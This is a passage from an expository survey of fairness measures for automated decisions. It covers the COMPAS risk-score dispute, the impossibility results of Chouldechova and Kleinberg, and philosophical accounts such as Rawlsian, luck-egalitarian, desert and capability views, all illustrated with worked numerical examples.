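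Hertweck and colleagues then test the most natural moral version of the rule, under which an institution should enforce parity if and only if the groups have equal potential and either measurement bias or *unjust* life's bias has produced a difference between them. The word "unjust" matters because theories of justice differ on which influences need correcting. Some philosophers see nothing unjust in parents reading bedtime stories to their children, even if the habit is more common in some cultures and raises test scores there.

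They reject this rule with two counterexamples. In the first, babies in both groups would naturally be equally likely to have a painful congenital disorder, but discrimination has forced mothers in one group to live near polluting factories, and their babies develop it more often. A treatment before birth cures the disorder but causes migraines. A perfect test would select more babies from the polluted group for treatment, which violates parity, yet nobody has reason to object. Enforcing parity would mean leaving a sick child untreated or treating a healthy one, who would then get migraines. So equal potential and unjust life's bias are not enough to justify parity.

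In the other counterexample, drones rescue people from a flood. One group lives mostly in the crowded city and the other mostly in the suburbs, so a system that maximises the number of lives saved sends nearly all the drones to the city. The groups live apart because of a mild preference for living near their own group, and nobody has suffered an injustice. Hertweck and colleagues think fairness still requires roughly equal chances of rescue, balanced against the number of lives saved. They admit that this counterexample is weaker, since someone who thinks only the total number of lives saved matters will not share their intuition.

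Medical treatment benefits only people who need it, and Hertweck and colleagues argue that many decisions made by models are similar. A student may suffer at a university that is too demanding, and a parolee who reoffends returns to prison with a worse record. Requiring parity can therefore hurt the people it is meant to help if it leads to selecting those who are likely to fail. But when qualified people compete for a scarce benefit, as in the training programme, somebody loses however it is divided, so the medical case does not show that parity is wrong there. Hertweck and colleagues conclude that the cause of a group difference is not enough to decide whether parity is right, and that the decisions' effects on people's welfare must also be considered.

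### Equal errors

Hardt and colleagues replaced equal outcomes with equal treatment of people who have the same true outcome. Their main condition, equalized odds, requires

P(Ŷ = 1 | A, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | B, Y = y) for y = 1 and y = 0,

where Y = 1 means that a person has the trait. With y = 1 this equalises true positive rates, and with y = 0 it equalises false positive rates. A weaker condition, *equal opportunity*, covers only y = 1, as Cole's criterion had in 1973. Applied to loans, it gives everyone who would repay the same chance of approval, whatever happens to those who would default. Unlike parity, both conditions always allow an institution to select exactly the people who have the trait.

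A developer can impose either condition on a finished model by giving each group its own cutoff, though equalized odds may also require random decisions. Suppose the training programme has room for everybody but uses the poor predictor, which is perfect for A and wrong about half of the 60 people it flags in B. B's true positive rate is 100% and its false positive rate is 30/70, or 43%. To equalise the false positive rates while still admitting everyone who is qualified, the programme would have to admit about 17 of A's 40 unqualified applicants at random, a form of levelling down. Equal opportunity requires no change, because both true positive rates are already 100%.

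Hardt and colleagues write that equalized odds makes accuracy equally high for all groups. This is true among qualified people and among unqualified people, but not overall. After the adjustment, the programme correctly classifies 83% of A and 70% of B, because a larger share of A is qualified and the programme identifies every qualified person.

Hardt and colleagues defend equal error rates by arguing that these move the burden of uncertainty from the creditworthy members of a badly predicted group to the lender, who can reduce it by collecting better data. Cole's rule has the same effect. Hardt and colleagues also acknowledge that their conditions depend only on how often group, outcome and decision occur together. They prove that no such test can distinguish certain situations with different causes, even if people would judge those situations differently. Equal true positive rates therefore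 do not guarantee that the recorded outcome is free of bias.

### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS is a commercial risk score from 1 to 10 that predicts how likely a person is to be arrested again. Courts use it when they decide whether to release defendants. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared scores from Broward County, Florida, with arrests over the following two years, counting scores of 5 or more as higher risk, and called the tool biased against black defendants.

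| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate (higher risk, no new arrest) | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate (lower risk, new arrest) | 28.0% | 47.7% |

COMPAS gave a higher-risk label to 805 of the 1,795 black defendants with no new arrest and to 349 of the 1,488 white ones. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS and was later renamed Equivant, rejected the charge of bias. Equivant's *Response to ProPublica* objects that these false positive rates do not account for the groups' different base rates. In the data, 51% of black and 39% of white defendants had a new arrest. Together with the error rates, these figures imply that a higher-risk label was correct for about 63% of the black defendants who received one and 59% of the white ones. The label's predictive value was therefore nearly equal for the two groups, though their error rates were far apart.

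Later analyses still found a gap in error rates between black and white defendants. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that a mistake in how ProPublica built its dataset had inflated the overall two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake changes the predictive values but has little effect on the error rates. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) found that, among defendants with no new arrest, the odds of a high-risk score were 2.6 times as high for black defendants as for white ones. The odds were still 1.72 times as high after adjusting for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge.

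### Why the measures conflict

Chouldechova showed that the two sides were measuring quantities that cannot both be equal in such a population. Let *p* be a group's base rate, PPV the predictive value of a positive decision, and FPR and FNR the false positive and false negative rates. As shares of the whole group, true positives are *p* × (1 − FNR) and false positives are (1 − *p*) × FPR. By the definition of predictive value, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives for each true positive, so

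(1 − *p*) × FPR = *p* × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV.

Dividing both sides by 1 − *p* gives Chouldechova's relation:

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ, unless every positive decision is correct. Suppose the base rates are 50% and 30%, PPV is 0.8 and FNR is 0.2. The false positive rates are then 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 20% and 0.43 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 8.6%. For 100 people in each group, the counts are:

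| Base rate | True positives | False negatives | False positives | True negatives | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 | 10 | 10 | 40 | 10/50 = 20% |
| 30% | 24 | 6 | 6 | 64 | 6/70 = 8.6% |

In both groups, four out of five people the tool flags have the trait, and the tool misses one in five people who have it. But the group with the higher base rate has more false positives and fewer people without the trait, so its false positive rate is higher.

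A developer has to let one of the three quantities vary. Keeping PPV at 0.8 and cutting the first group's false positive rate to 8.6% would raise its false negative rate from 20% to 66%. In the COMPAS data, Chouldechova estimated that the same correction would raise the false negative rate for black defendants to about 70%. The developer could instead give up equal predictive value. If both groups in the example had error rates of 8.6% and 20%, 90% of flags would be correct in the first group and 80% in the second. Chouldechova thinks this may be the better choice in some cases, and that separate cutoffs could achieve it.

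Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for risk scores without using a cutoff. They consider calibration within each group and two balance conditions, which require the groups to have the same average score among people who have the predicted trait and the same average score among people who lack it. All three conditions can hold only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates. All three can hold approximately only if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal.

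A short calculation explains why. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate *p*. If people with the trait have an average score of *x* and people without it have an average score of *y*, then *p* = *px* + (1 − *p*)*y*, and so *p*(1 − *x*) = (1 − *p*)*y*. If two groups have different base rates but the same *x* and *y*, the equation can hold for both only if *x* = 1 and *y* = 0, which is perfect prediction. The argument doesn't depend on how the scores are produced, so it applies to human judges who estimate risk as well as to algorithms.

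Equal error rates conflict with equal outcomes too. A group's selection rate is *p* × TPR + (1 − *p*) × FPR, where TPR is the true positive rate. Two groups with different base rates but the same TPR and FPR can have equal selection rates only if TPR equals FPR, so that people without the trait are as likely to be selected as people with it.

### Are unequal false positive rates unfair?

The impossibility results create a dilemma only if each measure matters for fairness. The philosopher Robert Long (2020) denies that equal false positive rates do in *Fairness in machine learning: Against false positive rate equality as a measure of fairness*. He imagines a teacher who grades papers from two class sections. In section 1, 20 papers deserve an A and 10 deserve a B. In section 2, 10 deserve an A and 20 deserve a B. In both sections, 20% of the Bs she gives go to papers that deserved an A, which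 is two of 10 Bs in section 1 and four of 20 in section 2. If a B counts as the positive decision, the false positive rate is 2/20, or 10%, in section 1 and 4/10, or 40%, in section 2.

Filbert, a student in section 2, deserved an A and got a B. He complains that A students in his section were four times as likely to get the wrong grade as those in section 1. Long answers that Filbert has no reason to wish he had been in section 1, since the teacher would have graded his paper in the same way, with the same 20% risk of error. Long argues that if nobody in a group has reason to prefer being in the other group, the inequality gives nobody grounds to call the procedure unfair.

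Long thinks fairness depends on where the decision-maker sets the cutoff, which should reflect how bad each kind of error is. Calibration matters because a score that exaggerates one group's risk has the same effect as a harsher cutoff for that group. Different cutoffs can be fair if errors do more harm to one group, and he thinks this may be true of detaining black defendants. But equalising false positive rates changes the cutoffs because the groups' base rates differ, regardless of how much harm the errors do. Suppose courts used COMPAS to give cash to people at high risk of arrest. To equalise false positive rates, they would have to require a higher score from black defendants than from white ones.

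Defenders of equal error rates base their argument on what people do. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that people in different groups who go on to behave alike should be treated alike, and that those who get higher risk scores without reoffending have done nothing to deserve them. Chouldechova shows how unequal error rates can lead to unequal sentences. If a high-risk label adds a fixed amount to a sentence, black defendants who do not reoffend receive an average extra penalty, compared with white defendants who do not reoffend, equal to that amount multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. With the COMPAS rates and a label that adds 12 months, the difference is about 2.6 months.

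Long replies that equalising the chances of people who deserve the same treatment makes sense only when the decision-maker knows who they are. If 150 people qualify for a trip and there is room for 120, a fair lottery gives each a one-in-five chance of missing out. A court does not know who will reoffend, so it can equalise error rates only by treating people with the same estimated risk differently. Long's objection therefore does not apply to the training programme when its predictor is perfect, because staff then know who is qualified and the division of 40 and 20 gives every qualified applicant the same chance.

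Long's argument is less convincing when a tool predicts worse for one group. In the training programme, the poor predictor's estimates are calibrated, but selecting the 60 people with the highest estimates admits nobody from B. A qualified member of B then has good reason to wish she were in A, where the predictor would have given her a high estimate. Long accepts that people can object to a procedure that exposes them to more error than necessary, so he could treat this as a complaint about accuracy. But a gap in error rates can be evidence for that complaint, and Hardt and colleagues measure the gap for a similar reason.

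Long also accepts that false positive rates can matter indirectly. Detaining many people who pose no danger may damage a community beyond the harm to the individuals detained, which would justify a higher cutoff for that community. Another problem is that COMPAS predicts arrests, whereas courts want to know about crimes. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If police are more likely to catch offenders from one group, both the error rates and the calibration of the score may be misleading.

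### Use in audits

These measures are still used to audit hiring software. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) reports the ratio of selection rates, the difference between them, and the *equal opportunity difference*, which is the disadvantaged group's true positive rate minus the other group's. It treats a ratio of selection rates below 0.8 as failing the four-fifths rule. Hertweck and colleagues cite a finding by Raghavan and colleagues that vendors of hiring algorithms treated this rule of thumb as a hard constraint. *Facets of Disparate Impact* (2025) states that employers have discarded even objective tests that fail the rule to avoid an investigation.

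An audit that uses both the ratio and the equal opportunity difference can set targets that no employer can meet. In the training programme with 60 places and a perfect predictor, the possible results include:

| Places (A, B) | Ratio of selection rates | Equal opportunity difference |
|---|---|---|
| 30, 30 | 1.00 | +50 points |
| 33, 27 | 0.82 | +35 points |
| 36, 24 | 0.67 | +20 points |
| 40, 20 | 0.50 | 0 |

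If the programme treats the four-fifths rule as fixed, a qualified member of B will be at least 35 percentage points more likely to get a place than a qualified member of A.

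## Theories of justice applied to fairness measures, 2018 to 2022

When an audit combines conflicting measures, somebody has to decide which one matters most. From 2018, researchers looked to political philosophy for reasons to guide that choice. Binns argued for this approach in the proceedings of the first Conference on Fairness, Accountability and Transparency. Some philosophers think discrimination is wrong because of the decision-maker's contempt or ill will, but software has no attitudes. Others think it is wrong because it fails to treat people as individuals, but every prediction generalises from other cases, as does an ordinary job test. Binns therefore turned to egalitarianism, the view that people are equal in some basic sense and that some inequalities between them need correcting.

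### Equality of what, between whom, and from what cause

Egalitarians have proposed equalising welfare, resources or capabilities, meaning what people are able to do and be. Other egalitarians care most about equal standing as citizens. Binns points out that most work on fair machine learning doesn't address what should be equalised and assumes that a decision is worth the same to everybody. This assumption is often reasonable for loans, but less so for recommendations, since users want different things.

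The right kind of equality may also vary between areas of life, which the political philosopher Michael Walzer called spheres of justice. A test for voters would be unjust even if everyone had the same chance to take it, but a test for job applicants may be fair. Binns suggests that equal opportunity may suit hiring and that equal outcomes may suit airport searches, because searching one group more than others damages social solidarity even if base rates differ. He also criticises developers who take their list of groups to protect from the law without asking why the law protects them.

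*Luck egalitarians* judge inequalities by their cause. They accept inequalities that result from people's own choices and informed gambles, and want to correct those that result from brute luck, such as being born with an illness. On this view, one objection to COMPAS is that its score used facts that people do not choose, such as belonging to a family or neighbourhood with more crime. This objection applies regardless of the score's error rates, and even though the score did not use race.

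Critics think luck egalitarianism is too harsh on people who choose badly paid but valuable roles. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's example is someone who gives up paid work to care for a dependent relative. Binns adds that a person might stay in a high-crime neighbourhood to improve it, and perhaps should not get a worse risk score for doing so.

Binns also treats past injustice as a relevant cause of differences between groups, so anyone choosing a fairness measure for COMPAS should ask why the base rates differ, although the answer may not settle the choice.

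### Effort and circumstance

In *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models of Equality of Opportunity*, Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues (2018) used the distinction between luck and responsibility to show what each fairness measure assumes. They borrowed a model from economics in which a person's prospects depend on circumstance, meaning everything the person is not accountable for, and effort, meaning everything the person is accountable for. Effort in this sense may include talent as well as hard work. They left it to experts in each field and people with a stake in the decision to determine what counts as each.

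If *F* is the distribution of benefits that people can expect, their version of Rawls's equality of opportunity requires

F(· | c, e) = F(· | c′, e)

for any two circumstances and every level of effort. People who make the same effort then have the same prospects. The luck-egalitarian version, from the economist John Roemer, replaces effort with a person's rank within his or her own group, because circumstances affect how much effort people make.

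Suppose years of education count as effort and gender counts as circumstance. Alice and Bob each have five years, Anna has three and Ben has seven. The Rawlsian condition gives Alice and Bob the same job prospects. Roemer's condition gives Alice the same prospects as Ben, because each ranks first in education within their gender. Bob may therefore get a worse job than Alice.

To apply this to a model, Heidari and colleagues define a person's advantage as *u* = *a* − *d*, where *a* is what the person gets and *d* is what he or she should get on the basis of effort alone. Different choices of *a* and *d* produce different measures:

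| Measure | What people should get (*d*) | What they get (*a*) | Kind of equal opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | The same for everyone | The decision | Rawlsian |
| Equalized odds | The true outcome | The decision | Rawlsian |
| Equal accuracy | The same for everyone | The error | Rawlsian |
| Equal predictive value | The prediction | The true outcome | Luck egalitarian |

In the loan example, *d* is 1 for someone who would repay and 0 for someone who would default. Someone who would repay has an advantage of 0 if the bank approves her and −1 if it refuses her, so her risk of a loss is the false negative rate. Someone who would default gains 1 if the bank approves him, so his chance of a gain is the false positive rate. Giving both groups the same prospects at each value of *d* therefore means equalising both rates, as equalized odds requires. The argument assumes that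 everyone who would repay is equally deserving, but Heidari and colleagues warn that the recorded outcome may reflect past injustice rather than desert.

Equal predictive value assumes that people are accountable for their predicted risk, whatever the actual outcome. Heidari and colleagues compare this to drunk driving, which the law punishes according to the risk, even if the driver causes no accident. They also describe an online course that predicts, from how students have studied, whether they will pass an oral exam. Those who fail must wait a year to try again, so a prediction of success should be equally reliable for students of every race.

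Heidari and colleagues conclude that the impossibility results are less troubling than they seem. Equalized odds and equal predictive value conflict because they rest on different moral assumptions, and usually at most one is acceptable in a given setting. This reasoning helps little with COMPAS, where both assumptions are doubtful. Using equalized odds would mean holding defendants accountable for being arrested, which depends partly on the police, and using equal predictive value would mean holding them accountable for a score based partly on their families and neighbourhoods.

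Their case for calling equal predictive value luck egalitarian is also weak. The proof assumes that people with the same prediction have the same rank within their groups, which is false if the groups have different shares of positive predictions. In the training programme with 60 places, the perfect predictor flags 60 members of A and 30 of B, so the person ranked 40th in A gets a positive prediction but the person ranked 40th in B does not. If staff gave people of equal rank equal chances of a place, each group would get 30 places. Applying Roemer's condition to decisions therefore produces equal outcomes, as race-norming did for the US Employment Service.

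Heidari and colleagues also tested what happens when a developer uses a measure whose assumptions do not hold. They predicted violent crime in 1,994 American communities and found that limiting differences in error left the disadvantaged group with much lower average utility than directly maximising the worst-off group's utility did. But they made up the utility functions for illustration, so the experiment shows only that such harm is possible.

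### Success and error rates as goods

Leben (2020), in *Normative Principles for Evaluating Fairness in Machine Learning*, treated a classifier's success and error rates as the goods to share between groups. His example is a tool that predicts whether prisoners will reoffend if a parole board releases them. It rates 600 white and 200 black prisoners:

| | White, reoffends | White, does not | Black, reoffends | Black, does not |
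|---|---|---|---|---|
| **High risk** | 270 | 30 | 90 | 10 |
| **Low risk** | 20 | 280 | 50 | 50 |

The last column of the next table gives the principle on which Leben thinks each comparison matters.

| Quantity | White | Black | Principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share rated high risk | 50% | 50% | Intention |
| Predictive value of a high-risk rating | 90% | 90% | Intention |
| Predictive value of a low-risk rating | 93% | 50% | Intention |
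| False positive rate | 9.7% | 16.7% | Compensation |
| True positive rate | 93% | 64% | Desert |
| Base rate | 48% | 70% | Contribution |

Under the principle of intention, designers are responsible for what they aim at, which is the ratings, and unequal error rates are a side effect. Leben attributes this view to Northpointe in the COMPAS dispute. The principle supports demographic parity and equal predictive value. The tool does well on both for high-risk ratings, but the principle also covers low-risk ratings, and half of the black prisoners rated low risk go on to reoffend, compared with 7% of the white ones.

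The principle of desert rewards people for their own work. In Leben's example, Alice puts three dollars into a venture and Bob puts in two, but Alice worked for only one of her dollars while Bob worked for both of his. Dividing the proceeds by contribution gives Alice three fifths, while dividing them by desert gives her one third. For a classifier, desert supports treating people equally if they are alike in factors they are responsible for, such as previous convictions but not their parents' education. The broadest version compares everyone who has the trait being predicted, which gives equal true positive rates. Leben mainly objects that nobody can separate work from luck, since even a tendency to work hard comes partly from genes and upbringing.

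In the parole case, these principles support complaints from different groups. White reoffenders can object that the tool catches 93% of them but only 64% of black reoffenders. Black prisoners who would not reoffend can object that they are 1.7 times as likely as similar white prisoners to be rated dangerous.

Leben uses "compensation" for the concern with false positives, meaning protection for people whom the classifier makes worse off than they were before, rather than redress for historical disadvantage. A group with no history of disadvantage would have the same claim to this protection. The idea follows Aequitas, an audit toolkit by Pedro Saleiro and colleagues, which recommends equal false positive rates for punishments and equal false negative rates for assistance. Leben objects that the rule ignores inequalities in benefits, however large, such as the much higher share of black reoffenders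 whom the classifier rates as low risk. It also ignores harm to the public when dangerous prisoners go free.

### Can a base rate be a contribution?

Leben suggests applying the libertarian idea of shares in proportion to contributions by treating a group's base rate as its "investment" in the classification. A gap in error rates is then fair if it does not exceed the gap in base rates. Libertarians, as he describes them, do not expect the classifier to correct for the luck or oppression that may have produced the base rates.

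The analogy with investment fails because the people who bear the errors did not produce the base rate. Alice gets a return on her own money. The ten black prisoners whom the tool wrongly rates as high risk did not reoffend, so they added nothing to the 70% base rate, yet this principle would excuse their greater exposure to error because 140 other people reoffended.

The result also depends on an arbitrary label. The ratio of the base rates is 70/48.3, or 1.45, and the ratio of the false positive rates is 1.72, so the tool counts as unfair. But an analyst could just as well call *not* reoffending the trait. The base rates would then be 52% for white prisoners and 30% for black prisoners, a ratio of 1.72, and the same errors would fall within the limit. If the analyst subtracted the rates instead of dividing them, the 7-point gap in false positive rates would be well within the original 22-point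 gap in base rates.

The idea is more plausible when the trait is something valuable that people produce, such as the loan repayments that provide a lender's income. Even then, each borrower contributes individually. This supports giving everyone who would repay an equal chance of a loan, but not giving a group more errors because fewer of its members repay. Not every libertarian would ignore oppression either, since Nozick's theory requires past injustice to be rectified.

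### A weight for historical deprivation

Leben accounts for historical disadvantage in a different approach, which adds up the benefits and harms of each outcome. In his example, detaining a prisoner who would reoffend is worth 300 units and releasing one is worth −300. Releasing a prisoner who would not reoffend is worth 100, and detaining one is worth −200. He then multiplies the values for black prisoners who would not reoffend by 1.4, because detaining them may prolong a historical cycle of deprivation in black communities.

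The weight changes whom the board should detain. If *p* is a prisoner's probability of reoffending and *w* is the weight, detention is worth 300*p* − 200*w*(1 − *p*) and release is worth −300*p* + 100*w*(1 − *p*). Detention is better when *p* is above *w*/(2 + *w*), which is 33% for a weight of 1 and 41% for a weight of 1.4. The board would therefore release a black prisoner with a 37% risk, using the weight of 1.4, but detain a white prisoner with the same risk, using the weight of 1.

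Petersen and Novick had proposed weights of this kind in 1976, and the difficulty is again how to set them. Leben derives the weight of 1.4 from the ratio of the groups' base rates. These rates measure how often people reoffend now, not how much deprivation they have suffered. A group with an equally bad history but the same base rate as white prisoners would get no extra weight.

In 2020, Leben left the choice of principle to developers, but his book *AI Fairness: Designing Equal Opportunity Algorithms* (2025) defends a single theory inspired by Rawls. John Miller's *In AI Fairness, Derek Leben Proposes a Theory of Algorithmic Justice* lists autonomy, equal treatment and equal impact among the theory's core principles. Under the theory, systems should reach a "minimally acceptable level of accuracy", ignore irrelevant attributes and provide equal opportunity. A minimum level of accuracy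 directly protects people for whom a model works badly, which equal error rates do not, because a model can be equally bad for everyone. The parole tool is correct for 92% of white prisoners and 70% of black prisoners, so it could fail such a standard for black prisoners alone.

### Desert and need

In *Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making* (2021), Kuppler, Kern and colleagues concluded that common fairness measures are only weakly connected to theories of justice. They found that the measures suit allocation by desert but not by need, priority for the worst off or strict equality among individuals. Their example is an employment agency that predicts which jobseekers will still be unemployed in six months and uses the predictions to assign training.

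Suppose 100 women and 100 men register with the agency, which has 60 training places. Because employers discriminate, 60 of the women and 30 of the men will remain unemployed without help. Demographic parity gives each group 30 places, although twice as many women need help. Kuppler and colleagues trace demographic parity to luck egalitarianism, because parity stops differences due to sex from affecting the allocation. That makes sense when people would otherwise lose a reward through bad luck, but here their bad luck is the reason to help them.

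Equal true positive rates handle this case better than Kuppler and colleagues' conclusion suggests. Equalizing the rates gives 40 places to women and 20 to men, so two thirds of the people who need training in each group get it. The measure works here because the trait it counts is a need. It is less suitable when need comes in degrees, because it treats someone facing three years without work the same as someone facing seven months. A priority rule would help the worse-off person first.

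Kuppler and colleagues also object to using equalized odds for prediction errors. It allows a model to make more mistakes about people who will be unemployed than about people who will not, and they see no reason why anyone should deserve more mistakes. They prefer equal accuracy for everyone, and would leave correcting injustice to the rule that turns predictions into decisions. But as Heidari and colleagues point out, accuracy does not distinguish errors that help people from errors that harm them. In Leben's parole case, for example, 50 of the 60 mistakes about black prisoners were low-risk ratings for people who reoffended.

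These attempts to match measures with theories disagree with one another:

| Measure | Heidari and colleagues | Leben | Kuppler and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Rawlsian equal opportunity | Intention | Luck egalitarianism |
| Equal true positive rates | Rawlsian equal opportunity, as part of equalized odds | Desert | Equal opportunity |
| Equal predictive value | Luck-egalitarian equal opportunity | Intention | Equal opportunity |

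Part of the disagreement is about what a measure distributes. Heidari and colleagues count demographic parity as Rawlsian only if everyone deserves the same, so an auditor who rejects that assumption cannot use Rawls to support parity. Naming a theory therefore does little to justify a measure unless someone also defends the measure's assumptions about what people are owed.

### Utilities, claims and patterns

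Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues (2023), in *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML*, proposed a general form that makes these assumptions explicit. An analyst specifies the utility of each outcome to the people affected (*U*), the groups to compare, who has equal claims (people with the same value of a feature *J*) and the pattern. If the pattern is equality, the requirement is

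E(U | J = j, A) = E(U | J = j, B),

where E is the average and A and B are the groups. If a positive decision is worth 1 to everyone and all have equal claims, this is demographic parity. If only people with the trait have a claim, it becomes equal true positive rates. Applied to loans, equal true positive rates therefore treat approval as equally valuable to everyone who would repay, and ignore what happens to those who would default.

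Besides equality and maximin, the pattern can be priority, which maximises a total in which the worst-off group's utility counts for more, or sufficiency, which requires every group to reach a minimum.

Baumann and colleagues use the example of a cancer drug with side effects. They assign a utility of 0 to a treated patient without side effects, −0.4 to an untreated patient, and −0.8 to a treated patient with side effects. Treatment is therefore worthwhile only for patients with more than a 50% chance of avoiding side effects, and the hospital uses that cutoff. Minority patients are less likely to meet it because the drug's trials did not represent them well.

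Suppose each group has 100 patients. In the majority, 60 have an 80% chance of avoiding side effects and 40 have a 30% chance. In the minority, 30 have an 80% chance and 70 have a 30% chance. Treatment gives patients with an 80% chance an average utility of −0.16 and those with a 30% chance an average of −0.56.

| Policy | Treated (majority, minority) | Average utility (majority, minority) |
|---|---|---|
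| Treat above a 50% chance | 60, 30 | −0.256, −0.328 |
| Equal rates, same total treated | 45, 45 | −0.292, −0.352 |
| Equal rates and equal utility | 30, 30 | −0.328, −0.328 |

Equalising treatment rates without changing the total number treated, by treating 45 patients from each group, makes both groups worse off. Fifteen majority patients lose a treatment that would probably help them, and 15 minority patients get one that will probably harm them. Treating 30 from each group equalises utility as well, but it is pure levelling down, since it makes the majority worse off and helps nobody. Priority favours the hospital's original policy. Maximin permits that policy but does not require it, because the minority does equally well when 30 from each group are treated. A sufficiency rule with a minimum of −0.34 would allow both of these policies and rule out treating 45 from each group.

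The example is unfavourable to parity because the hospital's cutoff is also the point at which treatment stops benefiting patients. If the hospital saved money by treating only people with more than a 70% chance, treating more minority patients with chances between 50% and 70% would help them. None of the patterns addresses the unrepresentative trials either. Baumann and colleagues want analysts to compare groups whose membership is a likely cause of unjust inequality. History can therefore affect which groups are compared, but it does not determine what anyone is owed. They acknowledge that Nozick's theory, in which justice depends on how people got what they have, does not fit their form.

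### What people can do with a decision

In *Measuring Justice in Machine Learning*, Lundgard (2020) argues that fairness measures usually assess the distribution of the wrong thing. He draws on the economist Amartya Sen, who objected in 1979 that Rawls measured justice by people's resources rather than by what they could do with them. Two people with the same income are not equally well off if one has a disability that brings extra expenses. Lundgard makes the same point about accuracy and positive decisions, which are valuable only as means to something else.

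One of his cases is a job platform that sends applicants an online test. Even if the platform sends the test to disabled and non-disabled applicants at a fair rate, a blind applicant may be unable to complete it if it does not work with her screen reader. Sending the same test to more blind applicants would not help them.

Another case is text-message autocomplete that predicts African-American English less accurately than standard American English. Tatsunori Hashimoto and colleagues used a maximin rule to improve accuracy for the worse-served group. Lundgard replies that some speakers might welcome better suggestions, while others might find it insulting for a phone to imitate their dialect. Hashimoto and colleagues tested the system on anonymous online workers without checking whether they spoke the dialect, so the results do not show how its speakers would react.

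Defenders of resource measures reply that institutions need a public standard that anyone can check. Accuracy is easy to compare between groups, whereas comparing capabilities requires more information, some of it private, and may not produce a clear ranking. Lundgard would accept a less exact standard if it improved people's capabilities. Baumann and colleagues' form can accommodate part of his objection, because it allows the same decision to have different values for different groups. An analyst could give an unusable test a value of zero, but would first have to learn from blind applicants that it was unusable.

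Lundgard adapts a five-step procedure for collecting this information. Developers and the people affected choose the relevant capabilities together, choose indicators for each one, score the indicators from 0 to 1 where that makes sense, combine the scores, and redesign the system until everyone reaches a minimum. They then raise the minimum. He describes the aim as equal capabilities, although the procedure follows the pattern of sufficiency.

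Averaging the scores, which he suggests as one option, could hide the problem he wants to expose. If a blind applicant scores 1 for being able to contact a human recruiter and 0 for being able to complete the test, her average is 0.5, which would pass a minimum of 0.4 even though she cannot apply for the job. Developers could avoid this by setting a minimum for each capability.

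## Equal accuracy, the worst-off group and levelling down, 2018 to 2026

A job test that does not work with a screen reader excludes blind applicants. More often, a system works for everybody but makes more mistakes about some groups than others. *Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, brought this problem to wide notice. It found that the accuracy of commercial software that classifies faces by gender varied with the race and gender of the person photographed. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) describes similar findings from medicine. During the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, pulse oximeters overestimated blood oxygen in patients from ethnic minorities, which delayed treatment for people with darker skin.

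Ordinary training methods contribute to such gaps because they minimize average loss, where loss measures how bad each prediction is. A small group has little effect on the average, so a model can do badly on that group and still have a low loss overall. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, treat accuracy as a resource that developers allocate, and draw on Rawls's difference principle for a better way to share it.

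### Three ways to share accuracy

Suppose groups A and B are the same size, and a developer can choose between three models.

| Model | Accuracy (A, B) | Average | Worse-off group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 96%, 80% | 88% | 80% | 16 points |
| Q | 90%, 85% | 87.5% | 85% | 5 points |
| R | 84%, 84% | 84% | 84% | 0 |

P is best on average. Q is best under maximin, because the worse-off group does best under it. R is best under strict equality, although R is worse than Q for both groups. With 1,000 people in each group, moving from P to Q causes 60 more mistakes about A and prevents 50 about B. Moving from Q to R causes 60 more mistakes about A and 10 more about B.

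P's average accuracy is only half a percentage point higher than Q's. If a correct prediction about someone in B counted for more than 1.2 times as much as one about someone in A, Q would have the higher weighted total. The average also depends on the sizes of the groups. If A made up 90% of the population, the average would be 94.4% for P and 89.5% for Q, but Q would still be the choice under maximin.

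The developer could reach equality more accurately than R does by starting from Q and replacing one in eight of its answers about A with a coin flip. On a yes-or-no question, this lowers A's accuracy from 90% to 85%, so both groups end up at 85% instead of 84%. *Minimax Pareto Fairness* (Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro, 2020) proves that a model with equal average loss for every group is no better for any of them than the maximin model. Anyone who insists on equality can therefore train the maximin model first and then make it worse for the groups it serves best. Martinez and colleagues leave that last step to policymakers.

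They restrict their own choice to Pareto-efficient models, those for which no available alternative is better for one group and at least as good for the others. P and Q are efficient and R is not. With two groups, the efficient model with the smallest gap is also the maximin choice. With three, minimizing the gap can conflict with maximizing the worst-off group's accuracy. If accuracies of 95%, 80% and 70% changed to 88%, 84% and 68%, the gap between the best-off and worst-off groups would shrink from 25 points to 20, but the worst-off group would lose two points.

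Maximin is extremely averse to risk, a weakness that critics of Rawls pointed out in the 1970s and that Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge. It ranks a model with 86% accuracy for group A and 85.1% for group B above one with 99% for A and 85% for B, even though A loses 13 percentage points and B gains only 0.1.

### Training without group labels

A gap in accuracy can grow over time, because people stop using a product that works badly for them and the developer then has less data about people like them. Hashimoto and colleagues model the number of users from a group in the next round as

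λ′ = λ × ν(loss) + *b*,

where λ is the current number, ν is the share who stay and *b* is the number of new arrivals. If the share who leave equals the error rate, the group settles at *b* divided by its error rate. With 1,000 arrivals from each group per round, model P would end up with 25,000 users from A and only 5,000 from B. Retraining on these users' data would then favour A even more. In one of the paper's examples, two groups start with equal numbers and similar accuracy, but chance fluctuations tip the balance. After 500 rounds, almost nobody from one of the groups is left.

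Online services often do not know which group a user belongs to. Hashimoto and colleagues' method therefore considers every way of reweighting the data, up to a set distance from the original, and minimises the average loss under the worst of them:

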